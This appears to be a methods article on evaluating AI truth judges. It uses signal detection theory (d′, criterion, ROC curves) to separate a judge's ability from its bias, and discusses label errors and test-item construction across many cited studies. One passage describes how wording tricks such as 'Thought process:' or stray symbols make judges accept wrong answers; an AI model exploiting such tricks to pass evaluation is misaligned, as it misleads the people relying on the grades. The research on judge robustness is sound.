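If Gemma and GPT-4o had graded the same 100 answers, Gemma's total would have been 25 points higher. Goldie and colleagues call these figures error rates, but they appear to be counts per 100 gradings rather than miss rates and false-alarm rates.

All the errors concerned units. The prompt included an instruction to treat "10" and "$10" as the same answer, but no general rule about missing or different units. Gemma and GPT-4o may therefore have been equally able to check the maths but applied different standards for units. A clearer instruction might have prevented many of these errors.

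Two judges can err in opposite directions on the same items even when they don't disagree about standards. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models write sentences from data about Czech and Slovak topics. The data was factual, counterfactual (with real names or dates swapped for others), or fictional (with invented names). As a side check, the researchers asked two judges to sort 540 of the sentences into these three groups.

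DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview called 44.7% of the counterfactual sentences factual, while Kimi K3 called 44.4% of the factual sentences counterfactual. The next table counts both counterfactual and fictional sentences as false, using figures calculated from the study's counts.

| Judge | Accuracy on true items | Accuracy on false items | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 87% | 45% | 66% |
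| Kimi K3 | 54% | 84% | 69% |

The two judges were about equally good at telling the groups apart, but DeepSeek tended to answer "factual" and Kimi tended not to. A test on false items alone would have made Kimi look almost twice as good.

These figures are rough because the labels describe the data behind each sentence, not the sentence itself. Kochelka and colleagues deliberately included sentences that did not match their data, so some sentences labeled "factual" were wrong, and Kimi may have been right to reject them.

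### When a judge gives no verdict on false claims

A judge can do worse on false claims than on true ones without often calling the false ones true. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, asked two language models to write news stories from scenarios with false details, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. They split the stories into single claims, checked each claim by hand and gave the claims to AI judges.

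The table shows GPT-4o's verdicts on the 697 claims from its own stories, of which 165 were true and 532 false. A verdict counts as correct even if GPT-4o gave the wrong reason for it.

| GPT-4o's verdict | True claims, no search | False claims, no search | True claims, with search | False claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 87% | 39% | 68% | 72% |
| Wrong | 2% | 5% | 15% | 13% |
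| None | 11% | 56% | 18% | 16% |

Without search results, GPT-4o was right about 87% of the true claims and only 39% of the false ones. It called 5% of the false claims true and gave no verdict on the other 56%, so most of the gap came from missing verdicts rather than from accepting false claims. When it did give a verdict, it was right about 97% of the true claims and 88% of the false ones.

How much this matters depends on what happens to claims without a verdict. If a news site sends them to a human checker, few false claims will be published. If it publishes everything the judge doesn't reject, that will include 61% of the false claims.

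Search results closed the gap and helped GPT-4o catch many more false claims, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 87% to 68% and its false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 15%. Yao and colleagues traced 55 of its 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results. They also suspect that GPT-4o sometimes treated an empty list of results as a sign that a claim was false.

### Why judges accept false statements

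Jain and colleagues call acceptance bias "agreeableness", which suggests that training causes it. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. If people prefer answers that agree with them, models may learn to agree, and this tendency could carry over into judging.

However, Jain and colleagues use the word only to describe the pattern of errors and did not test what causes it. A direct test would give a model the same true and false items before and after this stage of its training. Training towards agreement also can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are chat models too, yet GPT-4o marked correct maths answers as wrong and GPT-5.2 rejected most genuine software definitions.

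Yao and colleagues suggest that judges do better on true claims because they are more likely to have seen them in training. Their evidence is indirect, since they did not examine the training data. Without search, GPT-4o gave a wrong verdict, a wrong reason or no verdict for 80% of the claims from local news stories but only 39% of those from national and international ones, which usually get more coverage. But the local stories may have contained more false claims. The software definitions also count against Yao and colleagues' explanation, because the judges rejected genuine definitions they had probably seen in training.

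There is better evidence that plausible wording leads judges to accept wrong answers. In *SLMJury*, one small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, was right 96.0% of the time on a set of reworked maths problems when it answered at once, but only 85.5% when it reasoned at length. Its errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. The judge seemed to follow the solution's steps instead of checking the result. This pattern doesn't come from a controlled test, though, because the researchers did not vary how plausible the solutions were.

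Yulai Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wording more directly, on judges including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Phrases that suggested careful reasoning, such as "Thought process:", could make judges accept wrong answers more than 80% of the time, and so could symbols that weren't words. These were deliberate tricks, so the effect may differ in size for ordinary wrong answers, but they show that wording alone can cause a judge to accept a falsehood.

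## Separating a judge's ability from its readiness to answer "false"

When a new model or prompt catches more falsehoods, it may be better at telling true from false, or it may just answer "false" more often. Signal detection theory measures each separately. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces the theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static.

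### Suspicion and the threshold

The theory assumes that each item arouses some degree of suspicion in the judge, and the judge answers "false" when the suspicion exceeds a threshold. False items usually arouse more suspicion than true ones, but the two groups overlap, because some truths sound odd and some falsehoods sound plausible. The more they overlap, the worse the judge is at telling them apart. The threshold determines how many of the errors are false alarms and how many are misses.

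Signal detection theory can be applied to a language model without assuming that the model feels suspicious. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) uses the theory to measure models' performance, not to explain how they work inside.

Suppose that suspicion follows equally wide bell curves for true and false items, with the average one standard deviation higher for false items. The table shows the effect of moving only the threshold.

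| Threshold, compared with the average true item | Accuracy on false items | Accuracy on true items | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 standard deviations above | 31% | 93% | 62% |
| 0.5 above | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 0.5 below | 93% | 31% | 62% |
| 1 below | 98% | 16% | 57% |

On a test containing only false statements, this judge would seem to improve from 31% to 98%, even though its ability stayed the same. Balanced accuracy also changes with the threshold, and is highest when the threshold is halfway between the two averages.

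### Two formulas and a curve

Let *a* be accuracy on false items and *f* the false-alarm rate. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The two measures are then:

d′ = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*f*)

c = −½ × [*z*(*a*) + *z*(*f*)]

The first, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It measures ability, and zero means that the judge can't tell true from false. The second, the criterion c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means rejection bias, and a positive c means acceptance bias.

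These signs apply when the task is to detect falsehoods, and they reverse when the task is to detect truths. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act, calls a positive c "conservative". The word can therefore refer to a bias toward answering "true" or toward answering "false", depending on the task.

The same two rates give a point on a graph, with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and accuracy on false items up the side. If the threshold is so high that the judge never answers "false", the point is in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the judge catches more falsehoods and raises more false alarms, so the point moves up and to the right. It ends in the top right corner, where the judge calls everything false. The path it traces is the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve.

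A judge that guesses moves along the straight diagonal between those corners. A better judge's curve bows towards the top left, where a judge would catch every falsehood without a false alarm. The area under the curve, or AUC, is another measure of ability. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, and equals the chance that the judge finds a random false item more suspicious than a random true one.

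A judge that answers only "true" or "false" gives testers one point on its curve, and they have to infer the rest from the equal-width assumption. They can avoid this by asking the judge to rate its suspicion, say from 1 to 7, and calculating both rates at each possible cut-off.

### The software-definition judges again

For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, which caught 96.1% of the falsified software definitions and rejected 66.8% of the genuine ones, the calculation is:

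d′ = *z*(96.1%) − *z*(66.8%) = 1.76 − 0.43 = 1.33

c = −½ × (1.76 + 0.43) = −1.10

Claude Opus 4.6 caught 63.0% of false definitions and rejected 25.4% of genuine ones, so its d′ is 0.33 + 0.66, or 0.99, and its c is 0.17. GPT-5.2 is the more able judge by d′, although Opus has the higher balanced accuracy. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy is lower because its threshold for answering "false" is so low that it rejects most genuine definitions.

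The next table covers five of the six configurations, omitting GPT-5 Nano because the missing answers could change its d′ considerably. The last column shows the balanced accuracy each judge would have if its threshold moved to the midpoint and the two bell curves were equally wide.

| Judge | d′ | c | Balanced accuracy in the test | Balanced accuracy at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 1.33 | −1.10 | 65% | 75% |
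| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 1.28 | −0.95 | 66% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 0.99 | 0.17 | 69% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.79 | −1.38 | 56% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 0.65 | −1.09 | 57% | 63% |

Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's d′ from 0.79 to 1.33, a large gain in ability.

The figures also allow an estimate of how many falsified definitions GPT-5.2 would catch if it were less strict. Ejaz and colleagues' sample of its explanations suggested that it would accept about 75% of genuine definitions under a looser standard. If the looser standard only moved its threshold for answering "false", GPT-5.2 would catch about 75% of the falsified definitions instead of 96%. That would still be better than Opus, which caught 63% with about the same false-alarm rate.

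### What the comparison assumes

With 4,618 definitions of each kind, chance can't explain the gap between 1.33 and 0.99. The equal-variance assumption is a bigger worry, because one pair of rates can't test whether suspicion varies as much among true items as among false ones. If suspicion varied about 1.3 times as much among genuine definitions as among falsified ones, GPT-5.2 and Opus could be on the same curve and have the same ability. At a higher ratio, Opus would be the better judge.

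A ratio like that is plausible. Cacioli asked three small models factual questions and used the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence that the answer was right. The curves departed from the equal-variance pattern in all 42 conditions. For trivia questions at one common setting, their slopes imply that the evidence varied about 1.3 to 1.8 times as much for correct answers as for wrong ones. A second fitting method gave quite different ratios for two of the three models, and judging someone else's definition is a different task from answering a question. But the result is enough reason to treat GPT-5.2's lead as provisional until someone collects ratings and draws the full curves.

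A higher d′ is useful only if someone can move the threshold. A user who can't adjust either judge and cares equally about both kinds of error should still choose Opus when half the statements are false. If GPT-5.2 could reliably rate how likely each statement is to be false, the user could choose a different threshold to suit the use.

Changing a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, isn't a reliable way to move the threshold without affecting ability. Cacioli expected only c to change, but raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 also increased the AUC by 0.07 to 0.15, while the models answered fewer questions correctly. Higher temperatures changed both the answers and the probabilities attached to them. When a judge assesses fixed statements, its temperature can't change the statements, but it could still affect both the judge's ability and its threshold.

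### Eight judges of hotel reviews

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to make a judge more suspicious. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) tested three prompts on eight models, using 100 honest and 100 deceptive hotel reviews. The first asked neutrally whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. The second warned that the text "might be deceptive or truthful". The third told the models that half of the reviews were deceptive and asked for a one-word answer.

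Each pair of percentages below gives accuracy on honest reviews, then accuracy on deceptive ones. The d′ values follow from those percentages.

| Judge | Neutral prompt | d′ | Warning | d′ | Told half are deceptive | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75% / 59% | 0.90 | 74% / 75% | 1.32 | 74% / 60% | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86% / 53% | 1.16 | 39% / 80% | 0.56 | 52% / 74% | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 95% / 10% | 0.36 | 80% / 42% | 0.64 | 81% / 32% | 0.41 |
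| o4-mini | 96% / 7% | 0.27 | 98% / 8% | 0.65 | 85% / 32% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% / 10% | 1.04 | 98% / 12% | 0.88 | 97% / 27% | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92% / 33% | 0.97 | 74% / 43% | 0.47 | 61% / 50% | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% / 44% | 0.21 | 54% / 47% | 0.03 | 55% / 50% | 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58% / 52% | 0.25 | 53% / 50% | 0.08 | 22% / 79% | 0.03 |
| Average | 83% / 34% | 0.65 | 71% / 45% | 0.58 | 66% / 51% | 0.53 |

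On average, the models caught 33.5% of deceptive reviews with the neutral prompt and 50.5% when told that half were deceptive. Their accuracy on honest reviews fell by the same 17 points, so their balanced accuracy stayed at 58%. The average c fell from 0.86 to 0.48 with the warning and to 0.25 with the third prompt, while the average d′ fell slightly. The new wording made the models more ready to answer "deceptive", but there was no sign that it made them better judges overall.

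GPT-3.5 Turbo is the clearest case of a model answering "false" more often without judging better. Between the first and third prompts, its accuracy rose from 52% to 79% on deceptive reviews but fell from 58% to 22% on honest ones, which left it little better than guessing. o4-mini caught four times as many deceptive reviews with the third prompt as with either of the others, which Barkett and colleagues call an improvement, but its d′ was slightly lower than with the warning.

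The results for individual models are too noisy to rule out real changes in ability. With 100 reviews of each kind, the margin of error on a single d′ ranges from about ±0.35 to ±0.8 and is widest for models that accept nearly everything. If GPT-4.1 had rejected one more honest review with the neutral prompt, its d′ would have fallen from 1.04 to 0.77.

The two largest changes in d′ were declines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 1.16 to 0.56 with the warning, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 0.97 to 0.28 with the third prompt. Each decline is slightly more than two standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, and chance would produce about one change that large among the 24 possible comparisons between prompts. Sonnet's decline could also have occurred without any loss of ability if its suspicion varied nearly twice as much among deceptive reviews as among honest ones.

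Barkett and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models with non-reasoning ones. Across three pairs from the same companies, the reasoning models judged 59% of reviews honest and the others 71%. They suggest that reasoning makes models examine statements more analytically. But DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, accepted more reviews than its non-reasoning counterpart, V3, with all three prompts. In OpenAI's pair, o3 had an average balanced accuracy of 69.5%, compared with 57.2% for GPT-4.1, yet both had an average d′ of about 1.05. GPT-4.1 may have been just as able to spot deceptive reviews, but with a much higher threshold for calling them deceptive. Its extreme rates make its d′ estimate unreliable, and a larger test that collected ratings would settle whether the two models were equally able.

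A much larger study found a similar pattern in refusals of unsafe requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests with different system prompts. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a correct detection and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. All 13 models refused more readily when the system prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering, and the average c fell from 0.55 to 0.30.

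Ability changed less consistently. The average d′ was 2.46 when models were told to answer directly and 2.25 when they were told to answer only if the evidence supported it, but the direction of such differences varied between models. The three strongest models received only 28 to 30 requests each, so most of the evidence comes from the ten open-weight ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results make it more likely that the pattern in the hotel reviews is general, although refusing a request is a different decision from judging a statement.

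### Games that teach people to spot fake news

Psychologists have had the same problem when testing whether training helps people recognise fake news. In the online game *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes building a following by spreading misinformation, using tricks such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a shorter version about COVID-19. The idea, called inoculation, is that people who practise the tricks will recognise them later. Early studies reported that players rated fake news as less reliable after playing.

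In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five of those studies. Participants had rated news items on seven-point scales, so the researchers could draw full ROC curves without assuming equal variance. They also scored bias from −1 (a strong tendency to rate everything true) to +1 (a strong tendency to rate everything false).

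In one of the five studies, 96 people rated 18 fake and three true news items before and after playing *Bad News*. The original paper left out the true items and took the lower ratings of fake news as clear support for the game. With the true items included, the AUC rose only from 0.73 to 0.75, while the bias score rose from 0.07 to 0.24. The players had become more sceptical of all the news but not clearly better at telling true from fake. People who played *Tetris* instead showed no significant change in either score.

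Comparing how far belief fell for each kind of news doesn't separate ability from scepticism, because ROC curves are bowed. Suppose people accept 90% of true items and 41% of fake ones. If they become more sceptical and their ability stays the same, they might accept 78% of true items and 24% of fake ones. Belief in fake news falls by 17 points and belief in true news by 12, which looks like better discrimination but comes entirely from the change in threshold.

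The largest of the five studies, with 13,564 players in the reanalysis, did show a gain, from 0.88 to 0.91. But both of its true items were headlines that nearly everyone knew, about Donald Trump's plan for a border wall and Britain's exit from the European Union. Players were already so sure of these headlines that the game could hardly have made them doubt either one. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham therefore argue that the choice of items hid a general increase in scepticism.

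Across the combined studies, discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations among players and 0.09 among controls. The shift towards answering "false" was 0.57 among players and 0.16 among controls. The evidence for added scepticism is fairly good, but the paper's title goes further than the evidence on discrimination. The 0.08 difference between players and controls has a margin of error of about ±0.3, so a modest benefit is still possible.

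Supporters of inoculation replied with far more data. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, covering videos as well as games. They found that both formats improved discrimination without making people more sceptical in general. A sample this large can detect a gain that the earlier analysis could have missed, and their analysis also counted answers to reliable news.

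Stafford finds the result persuasive but not decisive, because all 33 experiments came from the supporters' extended research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as fake items that were unrealistically easy to spot, running more of them wouldn't remove it. A separate experiment, *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, found that the game made people more sceptical and had little if any effect on discrimination.

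Another disagreement concerns Indian headlines. An earlier study of 1,002 people in India found a clear gain in discrimination after *Bad News*, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set might have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. They found no significant change in discrimination or bias.

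The swap doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because discrimination didn't improve significantly even among the 74 people who saw the headlines in the original order. That group did become somewhat more sceptical, though the evidence for this was weak. Seabrooke and colleagues had no control group, and their sample was too small to detect a slight benefit reliably. Two of the three researchers had written the critical reanalysis, so the study wasn't an independent check.

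The main weakness of the Indian studies is that each test contained six fake headlines and only two true ones. A single unusually obvious or obscure true headline could therefore greatly change how well people seemed to recognise the truth, however many people took the test.

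## Collecting the true items

Testers need to choose true items as carefully as false ones. They should decide what counts as true, draw items from the kind of material the judge will assess, match them to the false items, check the labels and sort the items into groups.

### Deciding what counts as true

"True" can mean true of the world or supported by a particular document. If a news article contains a mistake and a summary repeats it, the summary is false even though the article supports it. Testers have to choose one meaning and use it both to label items and to write the judge's prompt.

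Test builders also need a rule for claims that are partly true. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 61,514 claims that professional fact-checkers had rated, counting "mostly true" as true and "partly false" as false. A judge that draws the line elsewhere can look biased on such claims, so it is safer to group them separately or leave them out.

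Claims that contain figures need a rule about rounding. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (Devasier, Putta and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write claims from statistical tables published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The model could round figures to make the claims sound natural. Two AI judges then compared each claim with its data. One judge, Llama 3.3, often called a claim false if it involved any rounding, so the researchers changed the prompt to allow minor differences. In the final results, Llama called about 1% of the claims false. The other judge, Qwen3, called about 5% false, mostly because of rounding.

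Testers can't tell whether Llama's first verdicts were right until they set a rule on rounding, because the verdicts were correct if figures must be exact but false alarms if rounding is allowed.

### Choosing and matching the items

Each item must contain enough information for someone to check it. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, give the example of a claim that "the senator" said the earth is flat, which nobody can check without knowing which senator. They had eight experts assess 1,230 claims from 29 misinformation datasets. Each expert found at least half of the claims they read impossible to judge without a web search, and some claims were too vague to judge even with one. Adding the speaker, date and place would help with many such claims. Testers should add these details to true and false items alike, or the extra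 detail will give away the label.

True and false items should also have similar topics, dates, lengths and styles. In TruthSeeker2023, a dataset of tweets, nearly all the tweets that mention politicians are labelled false, so a judge that called every tweet about a politician false would rarely be marked wrong for it.

Thibault and colleagues looked for such mismatches by training a simple classifier on each dataset using only its 40 most frequent words, leaving out words like "the". If so little information predicts the labels much better than chance, the true and false items differ in topic or wording. Six of the datasets of short claims failed this test, as did six of the nine datasets of longer texts. They ran a similar test with dates, and on two well-known Twitter datasets the date alone was a strong clue to the label. Testers could do the same with length.

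A matched test may understate how well the judge does in use, because real falsehoods may differ from real truths in topic and style, and matching removes those clues. A matched test is still better than an unmatched one for checking whether the judge responds to what a statement claims.

### Entertainment news and hard news

A judge can reject one group of true items far more often than the rest, and an average false-alarm rate can hide this. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Huiqian Lai gave four models without web search 1,800 articles labelled as real from GossipCop, a collection of mostly celebrity news. Two of the models rejected entertainment stories much more often than hard news, such as reports on crime or official investigations. The last column combines the two groups.

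| Judge | False alarms, entertainment (1,421 articles) | False alarms, hard news (379 articles) | False alarms, all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |

The gaps of 10.1 and 8.8 percentage points have margins of error of about three to four points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rejected very few articles of either kind and showed no comparable gap, though that alone doesn't make them better judges.

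DeepSeek's combined rate is 15.4% only because four-fifths of the articles were entertainment news. On a site where one story in ten is entertainment, the same rates for entertainment and other news would average 8.4%. An editor who saw only the average would not know that the judge rejects more than one in six of the site's true entertainment stories.

Part of the gap may come from how Lai formed the groups. DeepSeek sorted the articles by genre, using a prompt that described hard news as factual and neutral and entertainment gossip as exaggerated. Articles that DeepSeek classed as exaggerated would therefore tend to go in the entertainment group, and DeepSeek might also be more likely to call them fake. Two people who sorted a sample of 400 articles agreed with 93% of DeepSeek's labels, but their instructions also mentioned tone. GPT-5.2 did not sort the articles and had nearly as large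 a gap, so the sorting is unlikely to explain all of it. Grouping articles by something external, such as the section they appeared in, would avoid the problem.

To see whether writing style caused the false alarms, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the entertainment articles as hard news. DeepSeek rejected five articles before the rewriting and five after, but only two were the same. GPT-5.2 rejected 11 before and 16 after. The rewriting didn't solve the problem, but the test can't rule out some effect of style, because it was small and the rewritten articles were about 40% shorter, so they may have lost details that made the stories believable.

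Changing the prompt worked better, at least for DeepSeek. Lai took the 249 entertainment articles that DeepSeek had wrongly rejected and ran them again, once with the original prompt and once with a prompt that told the model it was an expert entertainment fact-checker. With the original prompt, DeepSeek accepted 94 of the 249 on the rerun, even though its temperature was set to zero. With the expert prompt, it accepted 77 of the other 155, or about half. The expert prompt did not make DeepSeek miss more fake stories. It caught 54% of 347 fake entertainment articles, compared with 51% with the original prompt.

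The true improvement is probably smaller than half. DeepSeek had just rejected all 155 articles, and another run with the original prompt would probably have reversed some of those verdicts too. Running both prompts on all 1,421 articles would be a fairer comparison, because it would also count any articles that DeepSeek rejected only with the expert prompt. The expert prompt also may not help other judges. In a pilot test with GPT-5.2, it corrected only three of 33 false alarms and caused seven new ones.

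Lai also read the reasons the two models gave for 85 of their false alarms. In 29 cases, the model treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify. In 21, it treated entertainment journalism in general as unreliable, and in six it did both. The other 29 fit neither pattern. One person categorized all the reasons, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Web search might settle many of the private-life cases, since a divorce filing or a public statement is often easy to find.

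Other useful groups include languages, topics, and claims with and without figures. Testers should choose the groups before they see any results, because if they try enough groups afterwards, one will look bad by chance.

### Recent events

A true report can look false to an AI judge if the event happened after the judge's training data ended. ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2024. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT answered a question about the raid with "That didn't happen", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?*

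Newer models have the same problem. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested four models on news passages from after their training data ended. The models saw one passage at a time and had to say whether it was fabricated. They had the date but could not search the web.

| Judge | Invented passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | 86% |
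| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | 66% |

A test on the invented passages alone would have put GLM last, although it had the highest balanced accuracy.

When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. This suggests that the models can tell invented news from genuine news fairly well, although Zhang and Stadie conclude that they cannot. The models seem to have been far too ready to answer "fabricated" when they saw a passage alone. The invented passages all supported a particular forecast, which may have made them easier to pick out than other false news would be.

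Testers should record the date of each event and keep events from before and after the judge's training cutoff in separate groups. They can check the cutoff by asking the judge about events from the period with web search turned off. Zhang and Stadie asked each model about 20 dated events from 2026, and every model answered "unknown" to all of them.

A judge's verdict on an unfamiliar claim also depends on which answers it can choose from. Devasier and colleagues gave a smaller Qwen3 model claims about OECD statistics without the tables and asked whether each was true or false. The figures were largely unfamiliar to the model, which could fill in a missing number exactly for only 2% of the claims. It labeled 87% of the true claims and 91% of the false claims as false, so its verdicts were barely better than guesses.

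Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, let a small Llama model answer "Not Enough Evidence" instead. Without documents to consult, it gave this answer for 47% of 500 claims, while a version that retrieved documents gave it for only 2%. The two studies used different models and claims, but ChatGPT's many "unsure" verdicts on true headlines fit the same pattern. A judge that can only answer "true" or "false" has to pick one even when it doesn't know, and the Qwen3 model nearly always picked "false".

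In tests by Saju and colleagues, GPT-4o seemed to do better on recent events. It correctly judged 80.5% of claims from after its training cutoff and 72.6% of earlier ones. But these figures leave out claims on which it gave no verdict, which made up 43% of the total and 52% of an even newer batch. They also combine true and false claims, so they can't show whether GPT-4o rejected more of the true claims from after the cutoff.

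Nobody yet knows whether some recent stories are true. *LiveFact* (2026), a test of fake-news detection, has a separate "ambiguous" label and nearly equal numbers of real, fake and ambiguous claims. Testers can include unsettled stories if the judge will have to handle them, but they should not count them as true items.

### Facts and opinions

The wording of a claim may also affect how accurately models judge it. Saju and colleagues found that all five of their models did worse on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions, by 10 to 19 percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, judged 64.8% of the factual claims correctly, compared with 78.8% of the opinions. The researchers suggest that factual claims require more specific knowledge, while models can judge opinions partly by their tone.

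The label "opinion" describes how a claim sounds, and GPT-3.5 assigned the labels. For example, it labeled as opinion the claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and therefore came from a laboratory, which most people would call a factual claim. The researchers checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 48, but a reader could easily think the finding is about matters of taste or value.

The gap could also come from a different mix of true and false claims in the two groups. Suppose a judge accepts half of all true claims and rejects 85% of false ones, however they are worded. It would be right on about 64% of a group in which 40% of the claims are false, and about 78% of a group in which 80% are false. This difference nearly matches GPT-4o's gap, even though neither wording is harder to judge. Saju and colleagues do not report accuracy on true claims separately, so their results can't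 show whether the mix explains the gap. Testers who expect both kinds of wording should include true and false examples of each, and calculate the error rates on true and false claims separately for each wording.

### Checking the "true" labels

Some apparent false alarms are labelling errors, as in *Eval-Pair Matrix*. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that wrong labels most often arise when a test's builders label items by a rule without checking that the labels are right. Other wrong labels are copied unnoticed from older datasets.

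According to *FakeNewsNet* (2018), the real stories in the GossipCop collection come from E! Online because it is a well-known and trusted entertainment site. The "real" label therefore depends on the publisher's reputation, and some of the stories may be wrong. If so, some of the false alarms that Lai counted could be correct rejections.

The items where a judge disagrees with the label are a good place to look for labeling mistakes. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 items from 14 tests of whether a document supports a statement. They ran four models on the items and picked out 344 for which at least one model had disagreed with the label and given reasons that three AI reviewers approved. People then read all 344 and found that 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the model was clearly wrong on only 68.

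Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed which judges looked best. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second to fifth of nine judges. Most of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported", so items labeled false need checking too.

Wrong labels can account for nearly all of a judge's apparent false alarms. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini to find unsupported statements in machine-written summaries of news articles. Two people then reviewed cases in which at least one model disagreed with the original label. In the QAGS-C dataset, Gemini flagged 16 of the 113 summaries labelled clean, an apparent false-alarm rate of 14%. The reviewers agreed with Gemini on 15 of the 16, which would lower the rate to about 1%.

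The results were similar for SummEval, a larger dataset in which a summary counted as clean only if three experts all gave it a perfect score for consistency. In a sample of 100 disputed summaries, both models flagged the same 34 that were labelled clean, and the reviewers agreed with the models on all 34.

The review procedure favoured the models, though. The reviewers saw the models' reasons before deciding, and they had no shared definition of a hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussing a case, the two models' verdicts counted as votes. The original labels were probably wrong in many cases, but a blind review might have upheld more of them.

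*BlindToChange* (2026), a study of how AI agents deal with changed facts, uses a better procedure. For each type of question, the researchers took 100 answers that their judge had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. One researcher labelled all the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. A second labeller would make the check stronger, because some items are ambiguous.

The set should include items on which the judge and the label agree, since both can be wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected labels in a set of images used to test image recognition. The corrections turned 26% of one model's errors into correct answers and 13% of its correct answers into errors. Its accuracy rose by only one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. Rechecking only the errors would have made it appear to rise by about nine points.

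The same thing can happen with a judge of truth. Suppose a judge rejects 150 of 1,000 items labelled true, and reviewers find that 60 of the 150 are actually false. They also check 100 of the 850 accepted items and find four false ones, which suggests about 34 among the 850. That leaves about 906 true items, of which the judge rejected 90, so its false-alarm rate is about 10% instead of 15%. It also caught 60 of the roughly 94 false items and missed about 34. If the reviewers had checked only the rejected items, they would have counted the 60 catches but not the misses.

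Using AI judges to approve the true items removes true claims that such judges tend to reject, so a test built from the remaining claims would make a similar judge's false-alarm rate look too low. Devasier and colleagues used this method, keeping only the model-written claims that both of their judges labeled true, about 84% of the total. This is a reasonable way to remove bad claims from a large dataset, but it missed some. Native speakers who read a sample of the approved claims marked 9% to 13% of those in English, Chinese and Spanish as bad, and about a third of those in Hindi, though some of the Hindi complaints turned out to be minor.

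## Making or collecting the false items

Testers can make false items by altering true ones or by asking a model to invent them. They can also collect errors that people or models have already made. A judge's accuracy on false items depends heavily on this choice. It also depends on whether the false items differ from the true ones in ways unrelated to truth, such as length or style, because a judge can score well just by noticing those differences.

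### Four ways to get a falsehood

The table shows each method applied to one true sentence: "Standby redundancy means keeping spare parts switched off until a failure occurs in a primary part."

| Method | Possible result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a word | "... until a failure occurs in a spare part." | The sentence may stop making sense |
| Delete a qualifier | "... until a failure occurs." | The sentence may be incomplete, not false |
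| Ask a model to invent a falsehood | "Standby redundancy means running every part at half power so that none wears out." | The model's style may give the item away |
| Collect a natural error | A student writes: "Standby redundancy means keeping a backup copy of the data." | Someone has to find the error and confirm it |

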